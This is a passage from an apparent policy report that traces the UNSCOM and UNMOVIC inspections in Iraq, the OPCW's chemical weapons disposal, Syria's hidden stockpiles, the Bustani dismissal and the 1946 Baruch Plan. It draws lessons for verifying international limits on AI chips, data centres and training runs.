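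This made the inspectors' task much harder. If Iraq had destroyed the missiles in front of them, they could have counted the pieces. Instead, they had to dig up scrap that soldiers had blown up, crushed and buried, and work out from it how many missiles there had been. Iraq said it had no documents to help them, but UNSCOM repeatedly found that this was untrue.

Iraq kept its biological programme secret from UNSCOM for about four years. UNSCOM found evidence of it in purchase records. Foreign suppliers had sold Iraq tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria, but Iraqi hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that. Iraq could not explain where the rest had gone. In July 1995 it admitted that it had grown biological agents for military use, but denied putting any into weapons.

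A month later Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government expected him to tell the inspectors everything. It blamed him for the concealment, handed over a large collection of documents that it said he had hidden on a farm, and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. UNSCOM had to withdraw some of its favourable conclusions because it had accepted Iraq's declarations as the basis for them.

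Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered all the weapons destroyed and that nothing remained. They had good reason to be cautious, because he had spent years deceiving them. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 and was dead within days. His claim about the weapons turned out to be largely true.

Iraq's main biological weapons factory was at Al Hakam, in the desert south-west of Baghdad. Iraq had described it as an animal feed plant, and it did make some feed. Its military-style fences and widely spaced buildings seemed excessive for that purpose, but inspectors had visited since 1991 without being able to prove it had another. After Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin there, UNSCOM ordered the plant destroyed. Iraqi workers blew it up under supervision in May and June 1996.

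UNSCOM therefore had to decide what to do with equipment that had legitimate uses but that Iraq had lied about. It destroyed the fermenters and the buildings. This was easier to justify than it would have been in 1991, because Iraq had since confessed. The decision would have been much harder if the same equipment had been in a factory with no record of weapons work.

#### Gaps that would not close

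By the end of 1998, the remaining disputes were mostly about quantities. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent and that the agent would have decayed by then. UNSCOM tested a dozen similar shells and found the agent still 94 to 97% pure. In July 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi record suggesting that the country had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it claimed, but Iraqi officials took the document back.

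None of this proved that Iraq still had usable weapons. The records could be poor because someone had hidden weapons or because the army had kept them badly during war. But UNSCOM could not certify a total without a starting figure it trusted, and for biological weapons it could not draw up a balance at all.

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM replied that the Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq, which controlled the evidence. Both positions were understandable. A government could keep inspectors from proving its guilt by shredding its files, but one that had disarmed might never be able to prove it.

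According to Inter Press Service, a 20-member UN panel concluded in March 1999 that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons has been eliminated". The panel also found that important issues remained, which many outsiders considered more serious than the panel did. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) credited UNSCOM with considerable results but said the chemical weapons programme had been hidden. Another Washington Institute analysis reported a belief that Iraq had a larger operational missile force than experts had previously thought.

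### Whose inspectors were they?

Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and kept paying their salaries, which quickly gave it experts on missiles and nerve agents. UNSCOM had no satellites or spies of its own, but an American U-2 spy plane took photographs for it from August 1991. Governments also told it what their companies had sold to Iraq. According to the Washington Institute, most were reluctant at first because the information was embarrassing, and agreed only once they trusted UNSCOM to be discreet.

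UNSCOM came to depend more on foreign intelligence agencies after Kamel's defection. It had learned that Iraqi security units were moving files and equipment to avoid inspections. From 1996, inspectors carried radio scanners and recorded these units' messages as a team approached a site, hoping to hear an order to move something. The messages were often in code, and UNSCOM needed American, British and Israeli intelligence agencies to interpret them.

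The same units protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States wanted to overthrow. A recording that helped an inspector find a truck full of documents might also help the United States find him. UNSCOM could promise to use the recordings only for disarmament, but it could not make an intelligence agency keep that promise.

In January 1999, a few weeks after American and British air strikes on Iraq, the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence for its own purposes. In March the *Washington Post*, citing American officials and classified documents, reported that American agencies had hidden listening equipment in the system that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. The agencies had reportedly used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi army for about three years without UNSCOM's knowledge.

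The people who had run the inspections gave different accounts:

- Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM from 1997, denied that it had spied for anyone. He said that it had accepted help from governments only in order to disarm Iraq.
- Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who led many of the searches for hidden material, resigned in August 1998. He complained at the time that the Security Council was giving in to Iraq over sensitive sites. In his 1999 book *Endgame*, he accused the United States of taking over the eavesdropping for its own ends and Butler of allowing it.
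- Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other Council members had tried to use the inspections for their own purposes, including to find out where Saddam Hussein was. He said that he had resisted, and that the pressure had grown after he left.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If American agencies hid equipment without telling UNSCOM, Butler could have sincerely denied spying that did happen. Ritter had fallen out with Butler and was selling a book, so his account of Butler's motives calls for some caution. Ekéus's statement carries more weight because it was embarrassing for an organisation he had led for six years. The evidence for the hidden equipment comes mainly from anonymous officials, but the US government never rebutted it in detail.

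Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, often to excuse its own obstruction, and now it had evidence. In December 1998 Butler had reported that Iraq was not cooperating and had withdrawn his staff, and the bombing had begun almost at once. Many of the targets belonged to the security units that inspectors had been studying. Russia, China and France objected to the strikes, Iraq refused to let UNSCOM back, and the Council was too divided to insist. For almost four years, the only UN weapons inspections in Iraq were routine IAEA visits to check declared nuclear material.

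### UNMOVIC and the Al Samoud 2

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its first chairman was Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had earlier led the IAEA. Its inspectors were UN employees, so they were not allowed to take instructions from their own governments. Because the UN paid them from Iraqi oil revenue that it controlled, no country could cut the commission's funding by withholding a contribution.

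Blix also changed how UNMOVIC handled intelligence. Governments could give it information but got nothing in return beyond its reports to the Council. This removed one reason for an intelligence agency to place its people among the inspectors. Some former UNSCOM inspectors thought UNMOVIC would lose experienced staff under the new rules, and that agencies would share less if they got nothing back.

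Inspections resumed in November 2002, under the threat of an American invasion. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it withdrew in March 2003. Blix later said that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites suggested by intelligence agencies, and that none of it was related to weapons of mass destruction.

The inspectors did find a banned missile. Iraq had declared the Al Samoud 2 and maintained that it was legal, but Iraq's own tests showed a range of up to 183 kilometres, above the limit of 150. Iraq argued that the missile would not fly as far with a full warhead and guidance system. Blix asked a panel of experts from several countries, who agreed that the missile broke the limit. On 21 February 2003 he ordered Iraq to start destroying the missiles, their warheads and launchers by 1 March. Iraq started on the last day allowed, and in a little over two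 weeks it crushed about 70 missiles with bulldozers while inspectors watched.

Blix's order to Iraq is the clearest case of an international official requiring a government to destroy working equipment that it had declared and wanted to keep. It helped that the rule set a numerical limit, that the evidence came from Iraq itself, and that outside experts checked the result. There was also a large American and British force across the border, and Iraq probably hoped that obeying would prevent an invasion.

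In early March UNMOVIC sorted the other unresolved issues into 29 groups and suggested what Iraq could do about each. The IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forged. Both bodies asked for more time, but the United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

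After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to look for the missing weapons. Because Iraq was under occupation, the group could search any building and question imprisoned officials. It published its main report in 2004 under Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman.

The group found no stockpiles. In 1991, Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme and secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons. It seemed to have given up biological weapons by 1996, when it lost Al Hakam. Saddam Hussein had hoped to restart some programmes once sanctions ended, but the group found no formal plan to do so. The findings contradicted the US government's main reason for the war, so the group is unlikely to have slanted them in Iraq's favour.

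UNSCOM was right that Iraq's accounts were incomplete. Between 2004 and 2011, American troops found about 5,000 old chemical munitions, according to a 2014 investigation by the *New York Times*. Most were corroded leftovers from the 1980s, and Iraq may well have lost track of them. The mistake was to assume that whatever Iraq could not account for was part of an active programme.

Iraq had little to hide, so it is still strange that it behaved as if it had a great deal. The Iraq Survey Group's main explanation was that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Officials were also protecting other secrets, including some that bore on his safety. The prospect of sanctions relief under the resolution gave him less reason to cooperate than intended. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end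 if Iraq complied on weapons.

### What carries over to AI

| | Germany, 1920–27 | Iraq, 1991–98 | Iraq, 2002–03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pressure on the government | Allied troops in the Rhineland and the threat of more | Ban on oil exports, air strikes | Sanctions and the threat of invasion |
| Inspectors' employer | Allied governments | Mostly their own governments | The UN |
| Hidden from inspectors | Arms work in the Soviet Union | Biological weapons, for about four years | No stockpile that the Iraq Survey Group could find |
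| End of inspections | Political settlement | Air strikes | Invasion |

Nobody could put the United States or China under the kind of pressure that Germany and Iraq faced. Neither has lost a war to the other, and both have nuclear weapons, large economies and a veto in the Security Council. Germany and Iraq therefore provide almost no evidence that a leading AI power would obey an order to shut down a data centre, but they show how much pressure such an order might need. Iraq gave up its Al Samoud 2 missiles while a foreign army was at its border, and those missiles were far less important to Iraq than AI chips are to the United States.

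The two cases are more relevant to smaller countries. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the United States and China could together demand that a country such as Brazil give up its AI chips. If they also controlled its access to new chips and foreign trade, it would probably hand over most of its hardware, as Germany did with its guns. But the German and Iraqi inspections both broke down after the powers behind them split, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing might not last any longer. The weaker country could also complain, as Germany did, that the rules bound it more tightly than the countries enforcing them.

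Coercion also worsened the commissions' record, because Germany and Iraq had accepted their terms under duress and had strong reasons to cheat. A government that joined an AI agreement because it feared superintelligence would want the agreement to work, at least at first, so it might hide less than Iraq did in 1991. But it would also be harder to inspect, because it could refuse access without risking an invasion.

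Some of the practical problems would arise whether or not a government had consented. The Allies never learned how many weapons Germany had at the armistice, and Iraq secretly destroyed weapons in 1991, which caused more than a decade of suspicion. The MIRI drafts would forbid owners to scrap chips without supervision, a rule that would have resolved many of the disputes in Iraq. It would not help with chips that have already disappeared, and a government accused of hiding some of them might be unable to prove its innocence, just as Iraq was.

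Evading inspection by working abroad, as the German army did in the Soviet Union, would also be easier with AI. Junkers had to build a factory there, but an AI developer can rent chips in another country and send the code in minutes. An inspectorate with complete access to one country would see very little of this work. Any agreement that left out a few countries with large data centres would have the same weakness as Versailles.

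Inspectors can count chips and examine their wreckage, as they could with Iraq's missiles. Model weights are closer to Iraq's bacteria. A small sample of bacteria fits in a pocket and is enough to grow a new stock, so the amount destroyed reveals little about what is left. UNSCOM addressed this by tracking the growth medium, which was bulky and came from foreign suppliers. The equivalent for AI would be to track chips and electricity rather than copies of the weights.

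The inspectors in Iraq also had much more time than an AI inspectorate would have. UNSCOM took four years to expose the biological programme, and needed evidence of a suspicious purchase and a defector from the president's family to do it. A large data centre could finish a banned training run within days or weeks. An AI inspectorate therefore could not rely on discovering a secret programme the way UNSCOM did, because the model would probably exist by then.

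Espionage would also be a bigger worry than it was in Iraq. Iraq mostly feared that inspectors would learn how it protected its president and its army, but the code and weights that inspectors would examine at an AI company are themselves worth stealing. UNMOVIC responded to the worry about spying by employing its own staff, but the UN could afford to pay missile engineers. Senior AI engineers earn far more than international inspectors, so a new body might have to borrow them from governments or from the companies under inspection. The November treaty draft would use American and Chinese inspectors who openly serve their own governments. Nobody could claim to have been deceived about whom they served, but third countries would have little reason to trust the findings.

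Blix's order worked partly because anyone could compare the missile's 183 km range with the 150 km limit. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow the same kind of comparison if inspectors could measure a training run's compute. An order to pause a model because of "worrisome" capabilities would lead to the kind of dispute the Allies had over German good faith, in which each side could interpret the same facts differently. The body would also have to specify what would end a shutdown. Iraq destroyed most of its hidden weapons in 1991, and UNSCOM finished destroying the declared chemical stockpile in 1994, but Iraq was still under sanctions when the invasion began in 2003.

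## Chemical weapons: the largest verified disposal programme

The OPCW, the chemical weapons agency, deals mostly with governments that have agreed to give up their weapons, whereas the commissions in Germany and Iraq took weapons from governments that wanted to keep them. The OPCW began work in The Hague in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. Members promise not to make, keep or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they own. In 2023 only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were still outside the convention, according to AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023). By then OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared.

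### How a government destroys its weapons

The owner does the work and the OPCW checks it, in five steps:

1. The government declares what it has. According to the treaty text in FAS's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*, it must give the total quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of each store, a diagram of the bunkers and a detailed inventory.
2. Inspectors visit each store and compare the contents with the declaration. From then on, the government may move the weapons only to a destruction plant.
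3. The government submits a plan, which the executive council reviews. It can choose its own method, except that it may not dump the chemicals in water, bury them or burn them in open pits.
4. The government destroys the weapons. Inspectors stay at the plant while it is running, and use meters, cameras and samples to check that nothing goes missing on the way in.
5. The government certifies that it has destroyed everything, and the OPCW checks this against its own records.

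A chemical counts as destroyed only if it has been changed in an "essentially irreversible" way. The MIRI drafts leave the methods for destroying AI chips to an unwritten annex, which could include much of this procedure.

Governments must also declare weapons they have sent abroad or received since 1946. OPCW's *A. Declarations* allows a government that no longer has all the details of a transfer before 1970 to report what it still knows and explain why the rest is missing. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for chips sold before anyone kept a register.

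The state that owns the weapons normally pays for both their destruction and the inspectors, but richer countries often helped. Germany has spent more than €350 million on destroying declared stocks in Russia and elsewhere, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament*.

Rivals also need to know that neither will be left defenceless during disposal. The convention therefore required owners to destroy at least 1% of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and the rest within ten. The treaty section headed *Order of destruction* calls this principle "levelling out", because the gap between a large stock and a small one shrinks at each stage. Russia declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Once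 both had destroyed 45%, the gap would have fallen from about 10,000 tonnes to 5,500.

The United States and China could destroy AI chips in stages too, though they would also have to limit the production of new ones.

### Sixteen years late

Countries with chemical weapons were supposed to finish destroying them by April 2007. Members could agree to extend the deadline to April 2012 at the latest, but Russia and the United States missed that date as well. In December 2011 the other members had voted, with only Iran against, to let both countries finish on their own timetables with extra reporting, rather than accuse them of breaking the treaty.

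Russia finished in 2017. The United States, which had started with weapons at nine military sites, destroyed its last sarin rocket in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, more than two months before its final target date. Both delays seem to have had practical causes rather than being excuses to keep the weapons. Russia was short of money in the 1990s, and Americans who lived near the storage sites objected to incinerators, so Congress told the army to find another method for the last two sites.

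The OPCW could do little except record the delays. The delays were tolerable because the weapons were old, under guard and of little military interest to either country. A similar delay would make the disposal of AI chips pointless, because an owner could keep using them until they were obsolete and only then hand them over.

Members also declared 97 factories that had made chemical weapons. They destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to civilian work with the OPCW's permission. For ten years after a conversion, inspectors could visit the factory at any time.

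These totals cover only what governments chose to declare. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied it. According to AFP, four members were suspected in 2023 of having undeclared stocks: Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria.

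### Syria joins under threat

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed more than 1,000 people by the US government's estimate. The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government and prepared air strikes. Syria, also under pressure from Russia, agreed to join the convention and hand over its chemical weapons to avoid the strikes, according to the Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

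The executive council can set its own terms for any country that joined after 2007, according to the OPCW (2025). It told Syria to get rid of all its chemical weapons by the middle of 2014. That gave Syria about nine months, while the United States took 26 years to dispose of a much larger stock.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its civil war ruled out building a destruction plant there. Syria destroyed one sarin ingredient itself, and by late June 2014 ships had carried the rest abroad. The American ship *Cape Ray* neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals at sea, and plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States destroyed the remainder. Syria also destroyed all 27 production facilities it had declared.

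The threat of force got Syria to give up its declared chemicals quickly, but it did not produce an honest declaration. From 2014, OPCW staff listed 26 problems with Syria's account and had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared. More direct evidence that the declaration was incomplete came in April 2017, when an air attack with sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

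A joint team from the UN and the OPCW investigated who was responsible for such attacks. In October 2017 it blamed the Syrian government for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's main ally, complained that the investigators had not visited the town. That autumn Russia vetoed three Security Council attempts to extend the team's mandate, and the team closed in November.

No member of the OPCW has a veto, so the others could act over Russia's objections. In June 2018 they voted to let the organisation identify attackers. A new OPCW team concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. In July 2020 the executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used in those attacks and any others it still had. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members took away its vote and its right to hold office in the organisation.

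Assad could easily live with that. The OPCW can also recommend sanctions or refer a case to the Security Council, but Russia could block any action there. An AI agreement could similarly let its members investigate without a veto, but that would not help much if enforcement still went through the Security Council.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. Assad had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW has information that more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons work.

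Between March 2025 and May 2026, inspectors visited more than 20 of these locations, took 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. Samples from rotting, buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared before inspectors could examine them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

The biggest discovery came in May 2026, at undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria. The Syrian authorities counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, along with materials for making sarin (Karabacak and Demir, 2026, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*). They detained 18 people, including senior officers. Britain told the Security Council that the discovery disproved Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed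 Over from Syria*).

In June Syria declared another production facility, two stores, some empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 of the bombs, all empty. They had not verified the destruction of any chemical weapons from Syria since 2014. Members had restored Syria's voting rights in July, and Russia welcomed this. But a machine transcript of a September Security Council meeting, the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), shows that Russia still accused OPCW staff of having dragged out the Syrian case for political reasons.

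The work in Syria is not over, and in early November inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Syria wants a timetable for finishing the inspections (Arab News, *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*).

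Even with a cooperative government, progress has been slow. Inspectors left in March 2026 because of threats in the region and did not resume site inspections until the beginning of May. Syria's ambassador told the Security Council that Israeli attacks had also forced the cancellation of visits. The government's consent gives inspectors access to sites, but the sites may still be unsafe, and inspectors still have to find what the previous government hid.

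Libya is a similar case. It joined the convention in 2004 and declared a stock of mustard agent. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government found mustard shells that he had not declared. So at least two of the eight countries that declared stockpiles omitted some weapons from their declarations, and inspectors learned the details only after the governments had fallen.

Inspectors had much the same evidence in Syria and Iraq: quantities that did not add up, missing documents and a government that had already lied. Most of the missing weapons in Iraq turned out not to exist, but many of those in Syria did. A gap in a country's register of AI chips would be just as ambiguous.

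Syria also shows that disposal can conflict with justice. In October 2025 the executive council allowed faster destruction on site in exceptional cases, provided the plans preserve evidence of chemical attacks. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem, because crushing servers and shredding drives could destroy the best record of what a developer had done.

### The inspection that nobody requests

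Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another's territory, and the accused has no right to refuse. The executive council has 41 members, and 31 of them would have to vote against the inspection within 12 hours to stop it. Under the September AI draft, at least eight of the fifteen council members must vote in favour of an inspection for it to go ahead. A powerful country would find a chemical weapons inspection much harder to block.

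No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, not even the United States while it was accusing Russia, Iran and Syria of hiding weapons. The convention does not let OPCW staff start an investigation themselves either, as the Director-General reminded members in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

The most likely explanation is that a request carries high political risk and might achieve little. The accuser has to name a site, which may reveal a spy or the quality of its satellites. The accused then has time to clean up, because it need not let inspectors into the site until 108 hours after they arrive in the country. It can also cover equipment and lock away papers that it says have nothing to do with chemical weapons. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim innocence and may ask for an inspection of one of the accuser's military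 bases in return.

In 1993, before the convention came into force, the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before a search in a Saudi port found none. China demanded an apology, and the United States was embarrassed.

Governments can also take the gentler step of raising a concern privately or asking the executive council to get an explanation. The convention's text, as published by the US government, requires the director-general to pass on a request for an explanation within 24 hours. The longer members go without requesting a challenge inspection, the more serious an accusation the first request becomes.

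A challenge inspection might not have worked in Syria, because inspectors would have had to travel through a war zone under the protection of the government they were investigating and choose among more than 100 possible sites. The threat of such an inspection may have discouraged some governments from cheating, but there is no good way to tell.

The delay would do more damage in AI. Chemical agents can leave traces in soil and metal for years, as the buried barrels did. Once an AI developer has wiped its records, inspectors can find out what its chips did only if somebody was monitoring them at the time. An AI agreement should therefore rely mainly on permanent monitoring and routine inspections, which nobody has to request.

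### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first director-general. In May 2000 the members unanimously reappointed him, a year before his first term ended. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* lists the US complaints, which included poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale.

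Bustani, however, believed that the Americans wanted him gone because he had been trying to persuade Iraq to join the convention. Iraq's membership would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country while the US government was building a case for war. The Americans may also have had genuine complaints about his management.

The United States first asked the executive council for a vote of no confidence in Bustani. The motion got 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, well short of the required two-thirds of all council members. The United States then called a special meeting of all member states, where abstentions did not count. On 22 April 2002, 48 countries voted to dismiss him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. He lost his job immediately, although fewer than half of the countries present had voted to remove him.

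Money probably influenced the result. The United States paid roughly a fifth of the OPCW's budget, and Bustani said it had threatened to withhold its contribution if he stayed.

Bustani took the case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no authority because the dismissal was a political decision. The tribunal rejected this argument and ruled in July 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful. It found that the reasons given were "extremely vague" and that Bustani had had no chance to defend himself before an impartial body. It reasoned that international officials would be open to political pressure if members could dismiss a director-general whenever they liked.

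The tribunal awarded Bustani his pay up to May 2005 and €50,000 in moral damages. It didn't rule on whether the American complaints were fair or whether Iraq was the real motive. It also didn't reinstate him; he hadn't asked for that, and the OPCW had already replaced him.

The ruling is a useful legal precedent, but it came more than a year too late to protect anybody's independence. A government that wanted to remove an inconvenient director-general could conclude from this case that doing so would cost a few years' salary, and that the organisation would pay it.

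The September AI draft also requires a two-thirds majority to remove the director-general. The Bustani case suggests that this rule protects the director-general much better if abstentions count as votes against removal. Allowing dismissal only for misconduct, after a hearing, would be safer still. The November draft is more exposed to financial pressure than the OPCW was, because the United States and China would pay the whole regular budget and either could cripple the technical body by withholding its share.

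### Chemical plants and data centres

The OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical companies, and this work resembles AI inspection much more closely than destroying old shells does. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules, largely by how much civilian use they have. Sarin is in Schedule 1 because it has almost none. Thiodiglycol, in Schedule 2, is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Phosgene, in Schedule 3, killed many soldiers in the First World War, but companies now use it in huge quantities to make plastics.

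Plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must declare it, and inspectors make routine visits to check, about 240 in a typical year before the pandemic. Companies accepted this partly because the convention protects their secrets. Its confidentiality rules have the same legal force as its main articles, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. In India, inspectors are accompanied by government escorts, whose duties include protecting the plant's confidential information, according to guidance from the country's National Authority CWC.

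National law supports the inspectors. Australia's law (Australian government, 1994) provides for "facility agreements", which set out in advance how inspections of a particular site will work. It also makes interfering with monitoring equipment an offence. International inspectors in Australia do not need police powers, because the Australian authorities can prosecute the company.

To protect a plant's trade secrets, inspectors analysing a sample can set the software to report only chemicals on the OPCW's list. They then learn whether the plant has made a nerve agent without learning the recipe for its new pesticide. Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre would apply the same principle to AI.

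An AI body could adopt size thresholds, agreements for each site, escorts, criminal penalties and tests that give limited answers, but none of these would give it the power to shut down data centres. The OPCW supervises the destruction of sarin, while it lets phosgene factories keep running and checks what they make. AI chips are far more like phosgene than sarin because they have many civilian uses.

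The converted weapons factories are probably the closest parallel to an AI data centre that has to stop one kind of work but continue another. But converting a nerve-agent plant to civilian use means tearing out specialised equipment, and converting it back would be slow and conspicuous. A data centre can switch from running a medical model to training a banned one by loading a different program. Inspectors visiting over the ten years after conversion would catch a chemical plant being rebuilt, but they would be much less likely to catch a two-week training run.

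Chemical companies also had less reason to resist than AI companies would. The main American chemical industry association supported the convention, because the convention's trade restrictions would have hurt American exporters if the United States had stayed out. The association's members did not sell sarin, so complying meant only some paperwork and a few inspections. Nvidia and the large AI developers would lose much more from limits on their most profitable products.

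## Nuclear control: the rejected 1946 authority, the IAEA and mutual inspection

Under the chemical weapons convention, companies kept their plants and let inspectors in. In 1946, the United States proposed a much more drastic arrangement for nuclear technology, in which an international authority would take over the dangerous plants. The Soviet Union turned it down. Governments later settled for the IAEA, which inspects plants they still own, and for treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other.

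### An authority that would own the plants

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to develop a policy on atomic energy. Much of the thinking came from a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a federal electricity company, and especially from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan for Atomic Weapons* quotes their report's conclusion that a ban on atomic weapons would give no security if it relied only on inspection.

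A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. If governments could own such plants, inspectors would have to judge what each owner intended, and the owner could change its mind after they left. The consultants therefore wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Countries could do safer work, such as making medical isotopes, under licence. A government with its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

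The consultants also worried that an authority that only checked other people's work could not hire scientists as good as one that did its own research. The Spectator (1946) agreed that inspection was not enough, partly because inspectors "would not always know what to look for". The proposed authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own.

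Joint ownership would make AI much easier to verify too. Inspectors struggle to tell what a cluster of chips is computing. If only a joint authority could own clusters above a certain size, inspectors would only have to find a large cluster that belonged to someone else. Small hidden clusters would still be a problem, and governments would have to take data centres away from some of the world's richest companies.

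### Who had to go first

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the authority and added "condign punishments" for countries that broke the rules. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. Evatt, in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from the Australian foreign minister, quoted the order in which Baruch wanted things to happen:

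1. Countries agree on a system of control, bring it into operation and set the punishments.
2. The United States stops making atomic bombs.
3. It disposes of its existing bombs under the terms of the treaty.
4. The authority receives full information on how to produce atomic energy.

The United States had about nine bombs at the time, and no other country had any. Five days after Baruch's speech of 14 June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament before control. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, telegraphed to Washington that the treaty would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy existing stocks within three months of its taking effect. They could work out the details of control later.

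Each proposal's sequence of steps left the other side exposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its mines while the United States still had the bomb. Gromyko's proposal would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go ahead without Soviet consent. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed instead that countries own their plants and that international inspectors visit periodically and send recommendations to the Security Council, where the veto still applied. The Western majority thought this far too weak, though it is quite close to what the IAEA does today.

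### Why it failed

The simplest explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and a plan that stopped it would have left the United States as the only country that had ever built one. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, from the University of Maryland's Digital Archive, introduces Soviet documents in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, follow the talks closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

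Others blame Baruch's changes. Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to TIME's *Faces to the Sun*, and Acheson thought the emphasis on punishment would make the plan fail. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes in an authority made up largely of countries friendly to the United States. But the veto was probably less important than it looked, because if a great power had broken the rules, the others could have stopped it only by going to war, with or without a vote.

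The harshest explanation is that the Americans never meant to give up their bombs. A 1949 parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand records the complaint that the plan "postponed everything essential". It also accuses the United States of losing interest in inspection as soon as the Soviet Union offered some. The second charge is unfair to Lilienthal's panel, which had argued from the start that inspection alone would not work. But Baruch gave no date for disposing of the bombs, so the complaint about postponement is partly fair.

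Stalin's bomb programme was probably enough to defeat any plan for international control, and the order of steps in the American proposal made it easy for him to refuse. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The United States and China would face the same argument about who goes first. In 1946 the two sides could not disarm in step because only one country had bombs. Both countries now have large numbers of AI chips, so they could dispose of them in stages, as was done with chemical weapons. Baruch's fourth step would be harder to copy, because once an American laboratory had shared its training methods with a joint authority, China would still know them if the authority collapsed.

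One modern proposal resembles the 1946 authority. Besides his certification scheme, Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies bring the largest training runs together in a heavily secured public-private partnership. He leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. China would probably see this much as Stalin saw Baruch's plan, as a request to accept American control first and discuss its own position afterwards.

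### What IAEA inspectors may do

Ten years after Baruch's speech, governments agreed on a more modest agency, the IAEA. Its statute keeps a little of the earlier idea, allowing the agency to require countries to deposit surplus plutonium with it in some circumstances. In practice, it never became the world's plutonium store. The agency promotes civilian nuclear technology as well as carrying out inspections.

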